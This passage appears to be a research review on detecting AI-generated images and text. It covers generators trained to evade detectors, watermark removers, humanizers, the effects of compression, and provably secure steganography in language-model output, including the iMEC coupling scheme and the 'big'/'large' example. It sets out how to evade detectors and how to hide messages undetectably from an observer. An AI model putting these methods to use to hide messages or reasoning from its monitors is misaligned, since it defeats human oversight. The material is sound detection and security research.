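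The choice of reward made a large difference. When Ye and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on human preferences instead, Effort's score fell from 14.85 to 12.75 with one preference model and to 11.46 with another. Preference training therefore made the images slightly easier for Effort to identify as generated, much as it makes text easier for Pangram to identify.

However, RealGen also had a round of ordinary supervised training, mostly on real images, before it was trained against the detectors. Some of the gain may come from that stage, and the published comparison of rewards doesn't separate its effect from that of the detector training. The low-level scores are also harder to interpret because prompt rewriting raised Effort's score by 6.6 points and OmniAID's by 9.4 without changing how the generator produces pixels. Both detectors must therefore respond partly to what an image depicts.

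Ye and colleagues don't report retraining a detector on RealGen's images. They also give average probabilities instead of detection rates, and no scores for real photographs. If Effort gives nearly all real photographs a probability above 90%, it might still catch most of RealGen's images at a suitable threshold. The decoder also suggests that a retrained detector would do well. FLUX.1-dev is a latent diffusion model, and Ye and colleagues describe training its diffusion component, not its decoder. If the decoder didn't change, the trace it leaves in images may well survive, and a method like Pandey's would be an easy way to check.

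### Text that evades one detector

*Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against* (Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known text experiment. It trained Llama-2-7B, a base model, against one detector at a time and then tested each generator against the other detectors. The table shows AUROC for three of the six open detectors and the median for all six. RoBERTa-large is a supervised detector from OpenAI. The other two are zero-shot methods. One uses the probability of the text, and the other, DetectGPT, uses how that probability changes when a program slightly rewrites the text.

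| Trained against | RoBERTa-large | Log probability | DetectGPT | Median of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Log probability | 0.86 | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| DetectGPT | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

Training a generator to evade one detector only sometimes helped it evade others. Training against DetectGPT weakened the other zero-shot detectors but made the text slightly easier for RoBERTa-large to identify. Training against the log-probability detector cut that detector's AUROC by more than half. It also cut the AUROC of a similar detector, which uses each token's rank instead of its probability, from 0.75 to 0.42, but it didn't make the text any harder for the two supervised detectors to identify. Apart from DetectGPT, the detectors that were hardest to fool gave the best transfer to other detectors. Nicks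 and colleagues attribute this to those detectors using features that any accurate detector would need.

Commercial detectors were vulnerable too. In a creative-writing test with a different chat model, Originality detected 89% of the generated texts at a 1% false-alarm rate before the model was trained against it, 32% after one round of training and 23% after a second.

Quality fell modestly. Human judges preferred the original generator's text to that of a version trained against Originality in 61% of judgements, although the two judges of each pair disagreed 40% of the time. The text became incoherent when the penalty was too weak. One passage began as a neuroimaging abstract and turned into a story about lost British battalions in Singapore.

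Nicks and colleagues also measured the generator's perplexity (the exponential of the average next-token loss) on human web text. Training against RoBERTa-large raised it from 8.7 to 9.0, or by 0.034 nats per token. The KL divergence rose by the same amount, or about 4 nats over a 120-token passage. The generator had moved away from human writing, by the measure that likelihood training reduces, while the detector's AUROC was falling toward chance. This counts against the idea that the generator had simply become a better model of human text. It doesn't prove that the best possible detector would do better than before, because KL can rise without total variation distance rising.

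Their results on length are more favourable to detection than their conclusion that longer text hardly helps after training. Roughly doubling the length of the texts raised RoBERTa-large's AUROC from 0.84 to 0.92 for the original generator, but only from 0.63 to 0.67 for the trained one. If the second half of a passage supplied as much independent evidence as the first, an AUROC of 0.84 would rise to 0.92 and one of 0.63 to 0.68. Longer text therefore seems to help about as much as expected even after training, though detection starts from a lower AUROC. By the same calculation, 25 independent passages from the trained generator would give an AUROC of about 0.95.

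### Evasion by simpler writing

In the Voight-Kampff competition at the ELOQUENT lab, teams submit generated texts for other teams' detectors to classify. For their entry, Tommasel and Rodriguez (2026), in *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab*, trained a small Llama model against their own stand-in detector, which supplied the reward. That stand-in detector classified 1 of the model's 66 texts as human before training and 65 of 66 after.

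Part of that success came from selection, because the system could try up to ten times per prompt and keep a text that passed, the tactic Wang and colleagues warned about for images. With a single attempt per prompt, 39 of 66 texts passed. The team's two entries placed only sixth and seventh against the competition's unseen detectors.

The trained model had mostly learned to write shorter, simpler text. Its average text shrank from 551 words to 374, and its score on a standard readability scale, where higher means easier, rose from 41.9 to 52.7. The share of repeated three-word sequences rose from 4.3% to 10.6%, and the ratio of distinct words to total words fell from 0.478 to 0.414. Shorter texts normally have a higher ratio, so this drop probably understates the loss of vocabulary.

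A detector trained on such text could learn its new patterns, and repetition looks like an easy one. But Tommasel and Rodriguez compare the trained model with the original and give no matching figures for human texts, so some of the simplification may have brought the output closer to human writing. A detector that associates plain, repetitive prose with machines could also flag more people who write that way, including some non-native speakers. The loss of variety is probably more useful to an investigator with many texts from one source, because a batch of short, similar texts can look odd even if each one looks normal.

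### Removing artifacts or moving them

Ye and colleagues treat a detector as a measure of artifacts, so they infer that a generator that passes more often has fewer of them. Another reading is that the generator has learned to pass one particular detector, and its artifacts have moved to features that detector doesn't use or reversed direction in the features it does use.

A better test than using held-out detectors is to train two new detectors with the same design and amount of data, one on samples from the original generator and the other on samples from the optimised generator. If the second does clearly worse on new samples, training the generator removed evidence that this kind of detector can use. If both do equally well, the evidence is still there in some form. Held-out detectors are harder to interpret because one that fails may share features with the reward detector, and one that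 succeeds may be responding to an old artifact that training never touched. None of the three studies that trained against detectors (RealGen, Nicks and colleagues, and Tommasel and Rodriguez) reports a comparison of two detectors trained in this way.

*Language Models Optimized to Fool Detectors Still Have a Distinct Style* (Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews, 2025), a reply to Nicks and colleagues, comes closer. It reports training Mistral-7B against Fast-DetectGPT on replies to Reddit comments, which lowered Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC from 0.72 to 0.18 and Binoculars' from 0.70 to 0.17. Reversing Fast-DetectGPT's verdict turns its AUROC of 0.18 into 0.82, so its score separated human from generated text better after training than before. This is the overshoot from the contractions example, and a retrained detector would learn the reversal.

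StyleDetect, which compares a text's writing style with a known machine example, scored 0.96 before training and 0.95 after it. Its only example came from the original generator, so training had hardly changed the style that StyleDetect measures. Training the generator against StyleDetect itself also left the score at 0.95. Rivera Soto and colleagues suggest that human styles vary too much for training to push the generator in a consistent direction, since one person writes in capitals and another in lowercase.

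They also averaged detector scores over several texts, and the generator trained against Fast-DetectGPT became detectable with just five texts. A 2026 version of the study, *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, adds that rewriting text in the styles of particular people can defeat StyleDetect on single documents. With enough documents, the human and machine texts became distinguishable again.

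In *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection*, Pedrotti, Papucci and colleagues (2025) ran something close to the retraining test, but without using a detector in training. They trained Llama and Gemma models to prefer human news articles over the models' own. In the ideal case, this leads to the same formula as a fixed detector's log-odds, with the same risk of overshoot. They also tested a linear classifier of linguistic features, which they seem to have trained only on the original generators' texts. Its F1 score, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.94 to 0.69 on Llama and from 0.97 to 0.70 on Gemma.

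They then remeasured how well the linguistic features separated human from generated articles, using Pillai's trace, a statistic that runs from 0 to 1. It was 0.7628 before training and 0.7635 after. If the features were normally distributed with equal spread in both groups, a linear classifier fitted to the texts from before or after training would be about 96% accurate. The texts were therefore as easy to separate as before, even though the frozen classifier had lost much of its accuracy. For Llama, 13 of the 18 features listed in the paper ended up further from human writing, including word length and the share of punctuation. A second version of the training, which concentrated on the features that best distinguished the two groups, lowered the trace to 0.7137. On the same assumptions, that would still allow about 94% accuracy.

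One text study, *Stochastic Parrots Looking for Stochastic Parrots* (Da Silva Gameiro, Kucharavy and Guerraoui, 2023), found the opposite: an optimised generator could defeat even new detectors trained with all its outputs correctly labelled. Training new detectors is the right kind of test, and the result suggests that the generator's training removed detectable traces. But the generator had access to the detectors' reference human texts, so it may have learned to match those texts. The new detectors may also have been too weak to pick up any traces that remained.

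In experiments with GANs, Schwarz and colleagues added a spectral discriminator that kept learning during training. It removed much of the spectral evidence from small images of cats but little from large images of faces. The formula predicts that, with a fixed detector, the outcome depends on how far training goes. A detector retrained at regular intervals should identify the generator less reliably at first, then more reliably again once the generator overshoots.

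## Edits made after generation and the traces they leave

Someone who can't retrain a generator can still edit its outputs. Editing leaves its own statistical traces, so a detector's result depends on both the generator and the edit, and the generator's training objective can predict only part of that result.

A lot depends on whether real items go through the same edit. Suppose a phrase appears in 20% of human texts and 50% of generated ones, and the texts are otherwise alike. TV is then 0.3. A tool that deletes the phrase from every generated text leaves a gap of 0.2 in the other direction, because now only people use the phrase. If everybody's text went through the tool, the gap would be zero. In general, an edit $K$ that applies to both kinds of item can't make them easier to tell apart:

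$$TV(K(P),K(Q))\le TV(P,Q)$$

This is because anyone holding the unedited items could apply the edit themselves and then run the same detector. The inequality doesn't limit $TV(P,K(Q))$, the distance when only the generated items are edited, which can be larger or smaller than the distance before the edit.

### Removing a watermark from an image

Some companies embed a faint pattern, or watermark, in their generators' images so that a program with a secret key, called a verifier, can recognise them later. Researchers usually count a removal tool as successful if the verifier no longer recognises the image and the image still looks good. In *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough*, Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026) asked whether the image can then pass as an ordinary one. For each of six removal methods from four families, they trained a detector to distinguish the method's outputs from clean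 images that had not gone through it. They also trained one detector on all six methods.

| Method | What it does to the image | Watermark removed | Caught at 1% false alarms | Caught at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnMarker | Adjusts pixels directly | 100% | 99.92% | 99.76% |
| WatermarkAttacker | Regenerates the image | 1.1% | 99.82% | 94.62% |
| CtrlRegen+ | Regenerates the image | 66.8% | 99.95% | 99.00% |
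| NFPA | Alters a compressed version | 100% | 99.59% | 93.73% |
| Boundary Leakage | Alters a compressed version | 31% | 99.53% | 98.83% |
| Watermarks in the Sand | Repaints many small patches | 100% | 99.09% | 96.23% |
| All six, one detector | | | 97.62% | 82.43% |

(The 31% for Boundary Leakage is its developers' own figure.)

Watermarks in the Sand, the removal method with the lowest detection AUROC, still scored 0.9979. WatermarkAttacker removed the watermark from only 2 of 186 images, yet its detector caught nearly all its outputs. The trace therefore comes from the processing, whether or not the removal worked. Several of the detectors were also trained on ordinary photographs that had gone through the remover, and they flag those too, so the trace isn't evidence that AI made the picture.

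Goonatilake and Ateniese then counted how many images had lost the watermark, still closely resembled the original, and were not flagged by the detector at the 1% setting. Only one of 750 met all three conditions, and it was also the only image that its detector missed. In the clearest case, UnMarker, all 150 images lost the watermark and stayed close to the original, but the detector flagged every one.

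Near-perfect results like these often rest on a shortcut, as they did with GenImage's file formats. To rule this out, the researchers converted every image to an uncompressed bitmap, which makes all the files the same size. On UnMarker's images, the AUROC of a classifier that used only file size fell from 0.765 to 0.5, while the detector being tested stayed at 0.9998. The researchers also kept all versions of a picture together in either the training or the test data.

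Another possible shortcut is recognising that an image has passed through a generative model, which happens in five of the six methods. The researchers ran the detectors on harmless images that had gone through a lighter version of the same processing, such as repainting about 2% of the pixels. The detectors flagged between 0.4% and 4% of them. Light processing therefore rarely gets an image flagged, but heavy processing might, so someone who extensively retouches a holiday photograph with an AI editor could still be flagged.

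Every detector in the study, including the pooled one, was trained on outputs from the same removal methods it was tested on, so the results don't show whether a detector would catch a new method. There is some reason to doubt that it would. A simple classifier using the pooled detector's internal features was 97% accurate at identifying which of the six methods, if any, had processed an image, compared with 14% for guessing. Some methods processed different kinds of pictures, which probably made them easier to distinguish, but their traces do seem to differ, and a seventh method could leave a trace that none of these detectors uses.

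The pooled detector is also the closest to what a platform would need, but its performance at low false-alarm rates is less impressive. If 1,000 of a million uploaded images had been through one of the six removers, the detector, set to a 0.1% false-alarm rate, would flag about 824 of those 1,000 along with about 999 clean images.

Evading one of these detectors was easy but still left detectable traces. Tiny pixel changes aimed at the detector for CtrlRegen+ let 99.97% of that method's outputs pass. A new detector trained on the altered images then separated them from clean ones with an AUROC of 1.000. Over three more rounds, attacks on the newly trained detectors succeeded at most 1.4% of the time.

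A remover that leaves no trace is possible in principle. Goonatilake and Ateniese describe an image as content $s$, which must stay, plus fine detail $c$, which can change without visible harm. Clean images follow the distribution

$$P(s)\,R(c\,|\,s)$$

and the watermark changes only how $c$ is distributed. A remover that kept $s$ and drew new detail from $R(c\,|\,s)$ would produce exactly the clean distribution, and no detector could beat guessing. They don't know how to build one for a real image generator, since it would have to learn which details naturally go with each picture.

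An easier way to avoid detection is to crop and resize the image, which can erase this kind of watermark. A detector may pick up traces of the resizing, but people crop and resize pictures all the time, and an edit's traces are suspicious only if ordinary images rarely have them.

### Paraphrasers and humanizers

In 2023, Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues built DIPPER, a model that paraphrases text, and showed that its rewrites largely evaded the detectors of the time while keeping the meaning. They also proposed a retrieval defence, in which the company that runs a language model stores its outputs and searches them for anything close in meaning to a suspect text. This method doesn't rely on artifacts, so the generator's training makes no difference, and rewording does little to prevent detection if the meaning survives. But it works only if the operator keeps such a record and lets investigators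 search it, which excludes models that people run on their own computers.

Paraphrasing can also destroy a text watermark. In *DAMAGE*, Masrour, Emi and Spero (2025) tested SynthID, Google's watermark for generated text. At a 5% false-alarm rate, its verifier detected 87.6% of watermarked passages before DIPPER paraphrased them and 5.4% afterwards, about what guessing would achieve.

Companies now sell "humanizers" that do this kind of rewriting, mainly to students. Masrour and colleagues, who work for the detector company Pangram Labs, reviewed 19 humanizers and paraphrasers and sorted them into three tiers by quality. They had GPT-4o compare each original with its rewrite and pick the more fluent one. It picked the rewrite 26% of the time for the best tier and 3% for the worst, where 50% would mean no loss of fluency. The worst tools inserted invented citations, strings of question marks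 and unintelligible sentences.

They then tested detectors on student essays, concentrating on the best tier of tools. At a 5% false alarm rate, humanizing cut GPTZero's detection rate from 99.7% to 60.0% and Binoculars's from 94.2% to 28.2%. But a large detector that Pangram trained without humanized text still caught 95.7%. So most of the humanized essays still contained usable evidence, and GPTZero and Binoculars missed much of it.

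Adding humanized text to the training set raised the detection rate of Pangram's detector to 98.3%. The improvement looks much larger at the detector's default threshold, from 73.1% to 97.5%, but some of that gain came from flagging more essays of every kind, as false alarms on human essays rose from 0.27% to 3.4%. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to evade the detector, it still caught 93.2% of the outputs at the default threshold.

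This detector learned something quite different from the watermark-removal detectors. For training, Masrour and colleagues humanized both human and generated documents, and labelled those that people had written as human. The detector therefore couldn't use the humanizer's style to tell them apart, and had to rely on whatever traces of the original generator survived. A teacher would probably want this, because a student who tidies up their own essay with Grammarly, one of the 19 tools, hasn't had an AI write it.

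But humanizers leave a style of their own, which sometimes makes text easier to detect. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) had a small language model lightly rewrite ChatGPT's answers to sound more human. The answers became more detectable, apparently because the small model added its own patterns to ChatGPT's. A second, heavier rewrite moved the detection scores toward the uncertain middle of the scale, but not cleanly into the human range.

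Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, found that the effect of humanizing depends on the detector. They had language models rewrite passages by US federal agencies in a deliberately stereotyped AI style, then passed these drafts through an open humanizer. The table shows how well five frozen detectors separated each version from the human originals.

| Detector | AUROC on AI drafts | AUROC after humanizing |
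|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.943 | 0.864 |
| RADAR | 0.717 | 0.650 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.567 | 0.688 |
| Binoculars | 0.543 | 0.654 |
| RoBERTa | 0.435 | 0.661 |

The researchers asked Jev, a general-purpose model that chooses between fixed answers, who had produced the text. It did best, but at its natural threshold it also labeled 24% of the human originals as AI. RADAR had been trained against a paraphraser, but that evidently didn't protect it from this one. The other three detectors were already near or below chance on the drafts, so their performance had little room to fall. The drafts are also unusual because they follow human originals more closely than a model's free writing would. Nobody retrained a detector on the humanized versions, so the experiment doesn't show how much evidence of their origin they contain.

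The same study also covers 11 commercial humanizers, using published scores from seven commercial detectors. The average probability of human authorship ranged from 13% for Undetectable AI to 96% for WriteHuman, so knowing that a text was humanized does little to predict its score. WriteHuman also changed or dropped a name or number in 11 of the 19 documents that contained one, more than any other tool, but Undetectable AI, which evaded detectors least, still did so in 6. Across all 11 tools, there was no reliable relationship between evading detectors and getting facts wrong.

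### Recompression, resizing and screenshots

Most images lose some evidence without anyone trying to hide it. JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, works out the strength $x$ of each frequency in the block, and rounds it to a multiple of some step $q$:

$$x'=q\cdot\text{round}(x/q)$$

The rounding steps are usually larger for high frequencies, and they grow as the quality setting falls. Suppose the step is 20 and a generator's trace raises a frequency's strength from about 0 to about 3. Both values round to zero, so the trace is lost. If the strengths are spread evenly instead of clustering near zero, adding 3 still changes the rounded value about 15% of the time, so a detector can recover some of the trace from thousands of blocks. But high frequencies in photographs are mostly weak, and many generators leave their traces there.

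*FAIR* (2026) points out that heavy JPEG compression also creates visible block edges. Real photographs compressed the same way get the same edges, so the edges don't help identify a fake. By the inequality for shared edits, the best possible detector does no better after compression than before.

Social media platforms compress images by different amounts. For *TrueFake*, Dell'Anna, Montibeller and Boato (2025) uploaded 60,000 images to each of three platforms and downloaded them again. Telegram saved them at a JPEG quality of 85, X at 87, and Facebook at 61 to 92. All three shrank large images, but X left those of up to 768 by 768 pixels untouched. The same fake could therefore keep its traces on one platform and lose many of them on another.

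Detectors vary a lot in how well they handle JPEG compression. *Learning Continuous Source Responses For Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) lowered JPEG quality from 100 to 30 without retraining the detectors. Accuracy averaged over real and generated images fell from 91.3% to 74.7% for one detector, GAPL, but only from 92.8% to 90.4% for the paper's own detector. *Degradation-Consistent Paired Training for Robust AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) gained 16 to 18 percentage points under JPEG compression by training on degraded images. A detector's failure on a compressed image is therefore often due more to its training than to the loss of traces during compression.

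The same effect is stronger after repeated sharing. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, sent 20,000 real and generated images through social and messaging platforms two to six times each. The detector SAFE caught 98.3% of the fakes before sharing and 0.9% afterwards, because it then classified almost every image as real. Another detector, DRCT, went from 93.5% to 92.8%. Printing the images or showing them on a screen, then scanning or photographing the result, reduced detection more. DRCT's detection rate dropped to 64.3%, and the detector DIRE, whose rate had not fallen after sharing, caught 1.4%.

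Damage to an image can make detectors mistake real photographs for generated ones, as well as the reverse. In *REALIS*, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) put images through random chains of up to five kinds of processing and found that false alarms on real photographs rose. The test images were already hard to classify because the team had closely matched the real and generated ones in content and quality. On the processed versions, the best detector had an AUROC of 0.752, even though it had been trained on the same dataset and on some simple kinds of degradation.

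A screenshot resamples the picture and often surrounds it with text and buttons. For *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 126 AI images that had circulated inside a larger picture, such as a post or collage. One detector, AIDE, caught 12% of the complete files and 35% after the researchers cropped them to the AI image. But detection rates changed by less than four percentage points for eight of the ten conventional detectors, so the surroundings were rarely the main reason for a miss.

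*Editing Away the Evidence* (2026) argues that ordinary AI editing may weaken watermarks in the same unintended way. The traces that watermark removers leave can also fade. Goonatilake and Ateniese recompressed both UnMarker's outputs and the clean images. At a 0.1% false-alarm rate, an earlier version of their detector caught 98.3% of the outputs before recompression, 91.9% at JPEG quality 90, and 27.8% at quality 85, the setting that Dell'Anna and colleagues measured on Telegram. The AUROC at quality 85 was still 0.994, so a detector trained for that level of compression might recover much of the loss, though nobody has tested this. After a simulated social-media chain of two compressions and a resize, the AUROC fell to 0.766 for UnMarker but stayed at 0.995 or higher for the other five removers.

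## Hidden messages: provable secrecy and optimisation against a detector

Steganography is hiding a message inside an ordinary-looking file or text. The ordinary item is called the cover, and the version that carries the message is called the stego object. Steganalysis is the attempt to detect a hidden message, whether or not anyone can read it. Hiding a message usually means altering the cover, which can leave traces, just as watermark removal does. But researchers have proved that some ways of hiding a message leave no trace. They have also spent years testing schemes designed to evade particular detectors.

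In 1983, Gustavus Simmons described the setting as a problem about prisoners. Alice and Bob are in separate cells and want to plan an escape. A warden, whom later papers usually call Eve, reads every letter before passing it on. An unreadable letter would make Eve suspicious, so encryption alone isn't enough. Alice has to hide the plan in letters that look ordinary.

### What counts as perfect secrecy

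Christian Cachin turned this problem into a precise definition in 1998. Let $C$ be the distribution of covers and $S$ the distribution of stego objects. A scheme is $\epsilon$-secure if

$$D_{KL}(C\,\|\,S)<\epsilon$$

and perfectly secure if the KL divergence is zero. The two distributions are then identical, so their total variation distance (TV) is zero and no detector can beat guessing.

A small divergence also gives Alice some protection. Suppose Eve's detector never flags an innocent letter and misses a share $m$ of the letters with hidden messages. The detector's verdicts can't separate the two kinds of letter better than the letters themselves do, so $\log(1/m)\le D_{KL}(C\,\|\,S)$, which means

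$$m\ge e^{-\epsilon}$$

With $\epsilon=0.1$ nats, Eve misses at least 90% of the hidden messages. With $\epsilon=1$, the guarantee drops to 37%.

### Letting the message choose the words

Suppose a language model is about to write one of four words, each with a probability of 25%. Alice wants to send Bob two bits. She encrypts them with a key they share, so that 00, 01, 10 and 11 are equally likely, and uses the encrypted bits to choose the word. Bob runs the same model, sees which word Alice chose, and decrypts the two bits. Eve, an eavesdropper, sees each word with the same 25% probability as if there were no message.

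Words are rarely equally likely, though. Suppose the model would write "big" 60% of the time and "large" 40% of the time, and Alice has one encrypted bit. If she wrote "big" for 0 and "large" for 1, each word would appear half the time, and Eve could notice the change over many letters. Alice can use this table instead.

| Encrypted bit | "big" | "large" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
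| 1 | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Total | 60% | 40% | 100% |

When the hidden bit is 0, the sender always writes "big". When it is 1, she writes "big" a fifth of the time and "large" otherwise. Overall, each word appears with the probability the model gives it, so the text doesn't reveal that it contains a message.

Mathematicians call such a table a coupling. Its row totals match the distribution of encrypted messages, and its column totals match the distribution of covers. Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*, proved that a scheme is perfectly secure if and only if it follows a coupling. The proof is short. Any scheme $f$ gives each encrypted message $x$ some probability of producing each cover $c$. Multiplying by the message probabilities $X(x)$ produces a table whose row totals are automatically right. The column totals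 are the probabilities with which Eve sees each cover, and perfect secrecy requires them to match the cover distribution:

$$\sum_x X(x)\,\Pr(f(x)=c)=C(c)$$

That is also exactly what makes the table a coupling.

A coupling can be perfectly secure and still tell Bob nothing, as when Alice ignores the bit and lets the model choose the word. The information Bob receives is the entropy of the message plus the entropy of the cover, minus the entropy of the whole table. The first two are fixed, so the most efficient scheme uses the coupling with the lowest entropy. For the table above, Bob receives $1+0.97-1.36=0.61$ bits. If he sees "large", he knows that the bit is 1. If he sees "big", the bit is 0 with a probability of five in six. The coupling for the next word can then start from those odds and resolve the remaining uncertainty.

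Schroeder de Witt and colleagues built a method called iMEC that works this way on blocks of 10 to 20 bits. There is no known efficient algorithm for finding the best coupling, but fast approximations come within one bit of the lowest entropy and still match the cover distribution exactly. The researchers hid random 80-bit messages in the output of GPT-2, a speech model and an image model. The divergence they measured was no larger than the rounding error in the computer's arithmetic, while three earlier methods had divergences many orders of magnitude larger on these models. (They also state that 30 seconds of synthetic speech could hide 225 kilobytes. But their own figures of 24,000 samples a second and 0.35 bits of entropy per sample allow at most 252,000 bits, or about 31 kilobytes, so the unit should probably be kilobits.)

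*Shifting-Merging* (2025) describes Meteor, one of the earlier methods, as perfectly secure. The measured divergence suggests that such descriptions need checking against the software that people would run.

iMEC has practical limits as well. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) notes that Bob sometimes decodes a bit wrongly and that the method is slow for a language model's full vocabulary. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues had measured fewer than one wrong bit in a million with a strict stopping rule, so the error rate depends partly on how long Alice is willing to keep writing.

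*Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* (2025) describes a simpler approach by Ding and colleagues. To pick a word, a language model normally divides the line from 0 to 1 into segments, each as long as a word's probability, and draws a random number to select a segment. Alice and Bob generate the same random number from their key. Alice uses the number as it is to send a 0, or adds 0.5 to send a 1, wrapping around at the end of the line. The shifted number is just as random, so every word keeps its probability. Bob can read the bit whenever the two positions fall on different words. If one word has a probability of 90%, both positions fall on it 80% of the time and no bit is sent, so very predictable text carries few hidden bits.

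### What the guarantee requires

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that statistical steganalysis may have little value within Cachin's model. The restriction to that model matters because the proof depends on conditions that Alice often can't meet.

Alice needs a secret key that Bob already has. The usual assumption is that Eve knows everything else about the scheme, so she could decode the letters herself if there were no key. The key also hides patterns in the messages. If Alice sent an unencrypted "yes" every day, the same bits would make her more likely to choose the same words each time.

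She also needs the exact distribution of the covers. A language model running on her own computer supplies it, because the model gives the probability of every possible next token. Nobody has these probabilities for handwritten letters or photographs. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) weakens this condition for sources with a short memory, in which each symbol depends on a limited number of earlier ones. If words were independent, for example, "big, large" and "large, big" would be equally likely whatever the probabilities of the two words, so an encrypted bit could choose the order. But human prose doesn't have a short memory, and the paper shows that some assumption about the source is unavoidable.

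In 2002, Hopper, Langford and von Ahn relaxed the definition instead, requiring only that no efficient detector succeed. They proved that such schemes exist if one-way functions do. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography relies on them. In the basic version, Alice keeps drawing possible letters from the source until a keyed function of the letter returns the bit she wants. She doesn't need to know the letters' probabilities. Sending one bit per letter takes about two draws on average, and sending ten bits per letter takes about a thousand.

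The cover must also have enough entropy, since a perfectly secure scheme can't hide more bits than the cover's entropy. If a model's next token has 2 bits of entropy on average, a text of 200 tokens can hide at most 400 bits. A model that always picks its most likely token can hide nothing, because it always gives the same answer to a given prompt. The training objective may therefore affect how much a text can hide. Post-training reduces variety of wording, so it probably leaves less room for a hidden message.

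The stego text must also reach Bob unchanged. If Eve paraphrases every letter, she can destroy the message without knowing whether there was one. Hopper and colleagues proved a version of their result that holds under limited changes of this kind.

Even when all these conditions hold, the guarantee covers only the hidden message. A coupling makes the stego text look like the generator's ordinary output, not like human writing. Let $P$ be the distribution of human text and $Q$ the generator's. Perfect secrecy means $S=Q$, so

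$$TV(P,S)=TV(P,Q)$$

and the text is exactly as detectable as AI text as it was before. Pangram, which flagged nearly all of Anand and colleagues' post-trained continuations, would be expected to flag just as many if every one of them carried a perfectly hidden message. The method therefore suits Alice only where AI text is unremarkable. If Eve expects human letters, she can confiscate everything that a model seems to have written.

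### The cost of small imperfections

Most image steganography starts from real photographs, so Alice can't match the cover distribution exactly. Each small mismatch adds to the evidence of a hidden message. Under the square root law, the amount of data she can hide at a fixed risk of detection grows only with the square root of the cover's size.

The words "big" and "large" show why. Suppose Alice uses the naive code, with "big" for 0 and "large" for 1, but only in a share $\beta$ of the places where the model chooses between them. The frequency of "big" falls from 60% to $(60-10\beta)$%. The divergence per place is roughly $0.021\beta^2$. It grows with the square of $\beta$, because a very small shift in frequency is disproportionately hard to notice. Over $n$ independent places the total is $0.021\,n\beta^2$. Keeping it at 0.1 nats allows her to hide

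$$n\beta\approx 2.2\sqrt{n}$$

bits. That is 22 bits in 100 places and 219 bits in 10,000. A hundred times as much text carries only ten times as long a message. With the coupling from the table, she could instead hide about 61 bits in 100 places and 6,100 in 10,000, at no risk.

If Alice used the naive code everywhere, the share of "big" would be off by 10 percentage points, and Eve would soon notice. Her error rates would be below 1% after 1,000 places, according to the formula for batches of texts.

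Andrew Ker and colleagues tested the law on images in 2008 and found that the payload Alice could hide at a constant level of detectability grew roughly with the square root of the image size. The law assumes that Eve knows, or can learn, what to look for. An imperfect scheme can go undetected for longer if its flaw is in a feature that nobody measures, and many designers of image steganography have in effect relied on that.

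### HUGO and the edge of its model

To hide a message in a photograph, Alice usually raises or lowers the brightness of some pixels by one step. She gives each possible change a penalty, and a coding method finds a set of changes that carries the message with nearly the lowest total penalty. How well this hides the message depends on the penalties. Changes in grass or gravel are harder to detect than changes in a clear sky, so they should have lower penalties.

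Tomáš Pevný, Tomáš Filler and Patrick Bas applied this approach on a very large scale in 2010 with a scheme called HUGO. They described an image by the differences between neighbouring pixels, and counted how often each combination of three adjacent differences occurs. They included differences from −90 to 90, which gives $181^3$, or about 5.9 million, combinations. HUGO keeps one set of counts for rows and columns and another for diagonals, so the model contains more than ten million statistics. It penalises changes more heavily if they disturb the counts, and so approximately preserves them.

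A year later, Jan Kodovský, Jessica Fridrich and Vojtěch Holub found a weakness in HUGO, which they described in *On Dangers of Overtraining Steganography to Incomplete Cover Model*. HUGO's model stopped at pixel differences of 90, so it didn't properly account for changes at very sharp edges, where larger differences occur. Embedding a message therefore distorted the number of pixel pairs with differences close to 90.

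Kodovský and colleagues added four features to an existing detector, all taken from the histogram of differences around that limit. At 0.4 hidden bits per pixel, the detector's error fell by about a third, from 19.58% to 12.84%, even though HUGO approximately preserved more than ten million other features. (Error in this field usually means the average of the false-alarm rate and the miss rate, so guessing gives 50%.) When they extended the model past the limit, the flaw disappeared.

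This is one of the clearest cases where knowing what someone optimised shows an investigator where to look. HUGO's costs ignored a range of differences, and the trace was at the edge of that range. But the flaw explains only part of HUGO's detectability. The detector was right about 80% of the time without the four features, so HUGO had also left evidence that didn't depend on the limit.

Kodovský and colleagues describe a similar problem with two other designs. The feature-correction method hides a message, then changes the image further to bring chosen statistics back towards their original values. MOD searches for embedding costs that make a particular set of features as uninformative as possible. Both methods were safer against detectors that used the features in their model, but more exposed to detectors that used other features. With feature correction, this can happen because every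 correction is another edit, which can disturb statistics the method was not designed to preserve.

An older case followed the same pattern. *Explicit Optimization of min max Steganographic Game* (Bernard, Bas and colleagues, 2020) compares two schemes for JPEG images, F5 and Model-Based steganography. Only Model-Based steganography preserves the distribution of individual frequency values in the file, yet it was easier to detect than F5 using features that describe how neighbouring values vary together. According to the paper, researchers came to see optimising against a specific detector as extremely dangerous, because they believed that closing one security hole might open others.

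### Retraining the detector in every round

Bernard and colleagues thought this fear was justified only when the detectors were too limited. If Alice optimised against every detector a flexible neural network could become, few weaknesses might remain. They therefore had Alice simulate the whole contest on her own computer before sending anything.

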